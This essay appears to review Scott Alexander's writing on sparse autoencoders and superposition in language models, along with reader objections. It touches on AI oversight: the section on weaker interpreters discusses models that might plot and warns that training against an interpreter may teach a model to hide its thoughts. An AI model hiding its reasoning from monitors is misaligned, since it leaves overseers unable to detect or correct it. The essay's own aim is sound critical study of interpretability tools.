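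These were general tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, so the results are only indirect evidence about deception. But they are consistent with Alexander's 2026 summary of the field, where he writes that attempts to use feature maps for work such as lie detection generally failed to outperform simpler methods.

Supporters of autoencoders can reply that autoencoders are mainly useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, and no one can label examples of a scheme that no one has imagined. Templeton and colleagues write that they might not have predicted the internal-conflict feature in advance. They also built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find some of their features. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most of the directions failed to change the model's behaviour as expected. They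 caution that this result may hold only when examples are few.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested part of this reply. Autoencoders looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple baselines achieved similar results. This reduces the autoencoders' advantage without eliminating it, because researchers with a labelled dataset already know where to look. Amodei describes a more realistic exercise, in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, though Amodei doesn't report how much the tools helped.

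Researchers could also combine the two methods by using an autoencoder to find an unexpected concept, then collecting examples of it and training a probe to monitor it.

### Race, fairness and the refused loan

To detect racial stereotyping, Alexander suggests checking how active the features for race are when an AI judges people. But a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that did most to make the model prefer "Sacramento" to "Albany", but they ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. An auditor would therefore have to switch the race features off and see whether the decisions changed.

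A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that even inactive race features would not make the decisions fair, because there are several conflicting definitions of fairness. A made-up example shows that the commenter is right. Suppose a lender approves anyone in a category where at least 80% repay, and groups A and B have 100 applicants each. Twenty people in A and 80 in B have a credit record, and 95% of them repay. Among those without a record, 85% repay in A and 45% in B.

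A model that uses race approves everyone in A and the 80 people in B who have a record. A model that ignores race rejects everyone without a record, because only 77% of them repay. It approves 80% of B but only 20% of A, so 80 people in A are denied loans that the first model would have approved.

Checking the race features would still show whether a model uses race, which matters for one definition of fairness. In 2026 Alexander added that, in practice, a model can find ways around developers' attempts to remove a concept. Removing 90% of its ability to consider race might not be enough for a company facing a discrimination lawsuit. But he still describes a race-blind AI as one that could make "provably non-discriminatory" hiring decisions, so he hasn't answered the commenter's objection.

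Another commenter asked how a map of concepts would help someone whose loan application an AI had refused. On its own it wouldn't, because the applicant needs to know the reason for the decision and what would have changed it. The Kobe Bryant experiment suggests a way to find out. Researchers could switch off one feature at a time, note which ones change the decision, and translate those into a sentence such as "you have no credit record". The method isn't reliable yet. Templeton and colleagues call their example "somewhat cherry-picked", and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps. Amodei points out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable.

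### Would a weaker interpreter be safe?

Most of this research doesn't test Alexander's idea of an interpreter too weak to plot, because the interpreters were stronger than the models they interpreted. OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2, and Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to rate descriptions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

A false description of a single feature is fairly easy to catch, because it won't predict when the feature is active. There is no comparable check for a claim about the whole model, such as that it isn't plotting.

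Activation verbalizers make the problem more pressing. Alexander writes that the easiest way to build one is to use one model as both interpreter and subject, which is an obvious weakness if the model might be plotting. A different interpreter might understand the subject less well. Verbalizers may also miss kinds of misbehaviour that their training did not cover. Developers who train a model until the interpreter stops reporting problems may only teach the model to hide its thoughts.

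### Alexander's verdict and Amodei's forecast

In his 2026 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the 2023 advance "muddled and subjective", though still good enough for some everyday work. One reason he gives is that different teams got different maps of the same AI, which fits the later finding that an autoencoder's features depend partly on its random starting weights. Another is that features turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed, so a feature for "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

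Alexander goes too far when he adds that strategies that worked on simple research models "failed to work on real language models". Templeton and colleagues extracted interpretable features from a commercial model and used them to change its behaviour. They acknowledge that they have not shown that any of these features are useful for safety.

Alexander concludes that current tools are "enough to help around the edges" but that nobody should rely on them as a solution. He was writing shortly after OpenAI faced criticism for design choices in GPT-6 that seemed to weaken its written reasoning. Some people suggested using interpretability instead, and experts replied that it wasn't good enough yet.

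Amodei was more hopeful in 2025. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, and said he would "bet strongly" on reaching it within 5 to 10 years. He also set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

Alexander's verdict is about present tools, so it doesn't refute the longer forecast. But the evidence from Mythos makes the 2027 goal look ambitious, because researchers still can't tell from a feature's label whether suppressing it will make a model safer. Amodei's own dates are also concerning, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date he gave for the MRI. He hoped chip export controls would give democracies a one- or two-year lead, part of which they could use for interpretability. If powerful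 AI arrives that early, even the whole lead would be too short to cover the gap.

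## How did readers respond, and were their objections sound?

Most of the comments under the essay were friendly, and several came from people who work in the field. One reader had spent several days "slogging through" the two Anthropic papers and wished they had read Alexander's version first. Another, who had co-written a paper on sparse coding that Bricken and colleagues cite, called this the most exciting direction in research and invited volunteers to join them. This commenter thought the next step was to work out how features connect to one another.

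Alexander picked out six comments in *Open Thread 305*, a post of news and links he published soon afterwards. One was by johnny_lin, the founder of Neuronpedia, a website that turns explaining neurons into a game. It had about 500 players, and roughly half of their explanations scored better than GPT-4's, which suggests that the players were about as good at the task as GPT-4. Neuronpedia's short-term goal was to train a model that could beat GPT-4.

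Commenters on a blog post are a self-selected group, so the thread can't show what most readers thought, and the objections in it vary in quality. One commenter pointed out that Alexander confused neurons with parameters, most of which are the weights on connections between neurons, when he gave GPT-4 "100 billion neurons." That is correct, but the commenter's estimate of 100 million to 1 billion neurons is also too high, because it assumes only 100 to 1,000 parameters per neuron. GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, or nearly 5,000 per neuron, and the ratio rises in wider models because each neuron has more connections. Even at 5,000 per neuron, 100 billion parameters would mean only 20 million neurons.

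Another commenter suggested that the packing in the 2022 experiment stops at eight features in three neurons because three bits have eight possible values. By that logic two neurons could hold only four features, but they hold five when the features are arranged as a pentagon.

### Is there a bigger AI inside?

The main technical dispute was over the essay's subtitle, "Inside every AI is a bigger AI, trying to get out". Alexander writes that the Anthropic team went on to "prove" that the real AI can run computations in a simulated one, and that in the pentagon example "there really is an abstract five neuron AI doing all the cognition".

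Elhage and colleagues are more cautious. They "hypothesize" that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", and they show computation in superposition only "in certain limited cases". Their example is the absolute value, which is the size of a number regardless of its sign. Two neurons can calculate it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is −3, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 3. The researchers found that a trained network could put many of these small circuits in superposition, so that they shared neurons. This is an experimental result about one simple function, and "prove" is too strong a word. It also comes from a different network than the pentagon one, which only compresses five numbers into two and expands them again, so it does no cognition that a five-neuron AI could take over.

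The commenter dyoshida, whom Alexander named in *Open Thread 305*, thought that talk of simulation was "a bit dramatic, possibly to the point of being misleading". In dyoshida's view, a network that represents 10,000 features in 500 dimensions is doing ordinary lossy compression, much as a flat map of the globe leaves out elevation. A real network with 10,000 neurons would probably represent about 50,000 features, so it would differ from the one that the small network supposedly simulates.

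That last point is a good one. The imagined network in the 2022 paper has a separate neuron for every feature and no interference, and training doesn't normally produce such a network. Its connections would also have to be unusually simple for the small network to imitate it. Two layers of 10,000 neurons have 100 million connections between them, while two layers of 500 have 250,000, so the small network can imitate very few of the networks possible at the larger size.

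The map comparison is a weaker argument. Nobody can recover a mountain's height from a map that omits it, but a network can recover sparse features with little error by using thresholds and the ReLU. Compressed sensing, which Elhage and colleagues mention, is a closer comparison. The absolute-value experiment also shows that a network in superposition can compute, which a map can't do.

Someone replied that dyoshida had not conveyed "just how hugely absurd the effect is". If one fixes how far two directions may be from perpendicular, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A short argument shows why. For two random directions in d dimensions, the chance that their overlap is larger than ε, positive or negative, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is below 1 as long as N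 is no more than

e^(dε²/4)

If directions may overlap by up to 0.3, 512 dimensions have room for at least 100,000 of them, and 1,024 have room for at least 10 billion.

However, the reply gives an allowance of 0.01% of 90 degrees as its example and adds that it can be as small as one likes. That is true only for enormous spaces. The allowance corresponds to an overlap of about 0.00016, and for overlaps this small a standard result called the Welch bound limits the number of directions to

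d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²)

For 10,000 dimensions this comes to 10,002 directions. Even with 20 million dimensions, the space would hold no more than about twice as many directions as dimensions. Networks of realistic size can therefore fit many more directions than dimensions only by accepting much more interference. Storing more features also doesn't add computing power, since a layer of 512 neurons applies only 512 ReLUs however many features it stores.

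An interpretability researcher raised a deeper problem in a later forum debate about sparse autoencoders, using the example of a model that draws animals on request. The model's first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty draw the animal from them. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". These features could mislead an observer into thinking that the model was simulating a much larger network with a neuron for every animal. The drawing layers never use the concept of a giraffe, and they would draw a unicorn if given the right fifty numbers, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

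The autoencoder's penalty encourages this mistake, just as it favours a single "blue square" feature over separate features for colour and shape. The effect is much stronger with fifty properties. If a giraffe has each property at strength 0.5, and the properties lie in perpendicular directions, the penalty is 25λ for fifty separate features and about 3.5λ for a single giraffe feature.

Another participant answered that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks, roughly one at a time. A model rarely needs to represent an animal's height, the mood of a Latin verb and a position in a computer program at the same moment, so it can use the same dimensions for all three. An autoencoder with a limited dictionary might also learn the fifty properties rather than the thousand animals, because its dictionary has to cover everything else the model does. This is a good reason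 to expect superposition in language models. But it doesn't justify treating the number of features in a dictionary as the size of a hidden AI, because some of those features may still stand for individual animals that the model represents as combinations of properties.

Alexander took the image of simulation from the 2022 paper but changed "larger" to "more powerful", which probably caused some of the confusion. The imagined network has more units, but it does the same job as the real one with less noise. One reader compared the simulation to imagining someone wiser and more loving than oneself and trying to act like them, which is very different. Another commenter objected that almost all neurons are polysemantic anyway, so calling this simulation is like saying that a lever is "simulating a larger lever". A more defensible version of Alexander's claim is that a network can behave roughly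 like a larger, sparser one when few features are active, which researchers have demonstrated for simple functions.

### Was the idea new?

Several readers with a background in linguistics or cognitive science were unimpressed. One had studied cognitive science in the 1990s, when "pretty much everyone" in the subject expected the brain to represent a cat as a complex pattern of activity. Another cited a 1969 article by the neuroscientist Karl Pribram. A linguist pointed to word2vec, an older program that represents words as vectors, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

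Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and that it is linked to population codes, the neuroscientists' term for representing something with a group of neurons. They present their main contribution as demonstrating superposition directly in networks where the true features are known. The best answer in the thread was that nobody is surprised to see neurons activate in clusters, and that the advance is a way to disentangle them. Anthropic shares the credit for that advance with another team, whose work Bricken and colleagues cite as a sign that the approach might extend to larger models.

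A further reply noted that superposition is almost the opposite of the older idea about the brain, in which "dog" and "cat" share neurons because they are similar. In superposition, "dog" and "apple" can share neurons because they are unrelated and seldom appear together, so the network rarely confuses them. A network can share neurons in both ways, but only superposition explains a neuron that responds to cats and cars.

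One commenter preferred a comparison with speech sounds. English has between 38 and 49 of them, depending on the variety, and linguists can describe them all with 14 yes-or-no properties. This shows how a few units can represent many things, but each property has its own meaning, and similar sounds have most properties in common. The example therefore resembles the animal-drawing model more than superposition, in which single neurons often have no clear meaning.

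### Is the choice of concepts arbitrary?

Another objection was to the word "monosemantic" itself. One reader asked whether green is a primary colour or a mixture, and whether a face is a basic concept or a combination of eyes, nose and mouth. One can describe a box by its length, width and height or by the areas of its three different faces, and neither description is the true one. Perhaps Anthropic's researchers had found the description people like best.

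A commenter replied that sparsity provides an objective way to choose the axes. If a model's activations are sometimes (1, 0) and sometimes (0, 1), only one number is active at a time. After the axes are turned by 45 degrees, both numbers are active every time, with a size of 0.71 each. The information is the same, but the first description is sparser, and easier to use because each input involves fewer features. The commenter added that sparsity may be a stronger condition than the theory needs. It may be enough that the activations don't follow a bell curve, since data made of independent, equally wide bell curves looks the same from every angle.

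Sparsity counters the claim that any description is as good as any other. In practice it narrows the choice but still leaves more than one possible description, because different runs find partly different features and researchers choose the size of the dictionary.

In 2024 a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who works on sparse autoencoders, developed a more thorough version of the objection. The researcher accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but doubted that a model's whole computation consists of directions that each have a simple meaning. Even "dog" may not be a simple concept, since "greyhound" could be a separate concept or a variation on it. Some directions may also have a clear function but no meaning that anyone could find from examples of text. Similarly, in an ordinary computer program, a variable that counts how often a step has run corresponds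 to nothing in the input or output.

The researcher's strongest argument is that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may represent the board internally, but it still has to choose a move on that internal board, which is almost the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point the explanation must end in circuits that simply produce the right behaviour. Similarly, saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" is only part of the explanation, because one still has to explain what activates the feature.

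The researcher later wrote that the argument should have been more confident, but granted that autoencoders are useful for exploring a model. The reader who complained about arbitrary concepts was therefore partly right. Sparsity gives researchers a reason to prefer one set of features, but they need other evidence to show that the model uses that set.

### Brains, genes and cells

Alexander ends his essay by asking whether human brains are also "full of strange abstract polyhedra" and simulate much bigger brains. He found one preprint on the subject, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, which reports evidence "consistent with the hypothesis" that neurons in image models and in the brain's visual cortex encode features in superposition. He jokes that "it has to be true - otherwise it would be unfair", but notes that this is a single surprising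 paper in a field full of hype.

His caution is justified. According to the passage he quotes, some combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than single neurons. That would also be true without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features along diagonal directions, both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons. To establish superposition, researchers would have to show that the brain represents more features than it has neurons available.

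One commenter who had recently attended a neuroscience conference was sure that brains do "this type of thing", because groups of cells represent places. Cells A, B and F might stand for one corner of a room, and A, E and F for another. This shows that neurons work in combination, but they may not do so to save space, as in superposition. Another commenter pointed out that brain cells die, and that a brain with only one cell for "tiger" could lose the concept overnight. Spreading each concept over many cells would prevent this, so the brain could have polysemantic neurons because it needs backup.

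A third commenter described an experiment in which mice learned to drink from the left pipe after one odour and the right pipe after another. Training increased the number of neurons that responded to only one of the odours when the two were very similar, and reduced it when they were easy to tell apart. The commenter took this to mean that neurons become more monosemantic when the task is hard. The result fits the idea that a brain reduces interference where confusion would do harm, but a neuron that distinguishes two odours may still respond to dozens of others.

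In *Open Thread 305*, Alexander also mentions a link from Benji York about 11-dimensional structures in the brain. These have little to do with superposition. A commenter explained that "dimension" here refers to the size of a group of neurons that all connect to one another, so an 11-dimensional structure is a group of about a dozen neurons.

Alexander was more enthusiastic about comparisons with biology. The commenter theahura had compared polysemantic neurons to the way many genes influence one trait, and sclmlw had compared them to the signalling pathways inside cells. Alexander suggested that reducing polysemantic parts to monosemantic ones might help with all these systems, and asked for someone who knew the subject to write about it at greater length.

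One commenter proposed training a large autoencoder on DNA and looking for units that match traits, such as being over six feet tall. The commenter admitted that researchers can't feed inputs into DNA and watch what becomes active, as they can with a language model. Another difficulty is that the autoencoder assumes only a few features are active at once, but thousands of genetic differences contribute to a trait such as height, each by a small amount.

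In the signalling comparison, sclmlw's example was NF-kB, a signal that seems to be involved in almost everything a cell does. Someone replied that NF-kB is a family of paired proteins. Five components can form 15 pairs, about 12 of which occur in nature, and chemical changes give each pair many more forms. Some of the apparent ambiguity therefore comes from using one name for different molecules, which weakens the comparison. An autoencoder couldn't separate these molecules if the measurements had already lumped them together, so biologists would need finer measurements first.

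By 2026 Alexander was comparing AIs with human minds on different grounds. His follow-up on Astral Codex Ten describes the Jacobian lens, a technique that finds the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a given word. When Claude has to name the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" becomes active, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers insert "China" instead, Claude names China's currency. Alexander likens these representations to the part of human thought that people can put into words. The comparison is about what the representations do, so it doesn't depend on whether brains pack concepts into neurons as AIs do.
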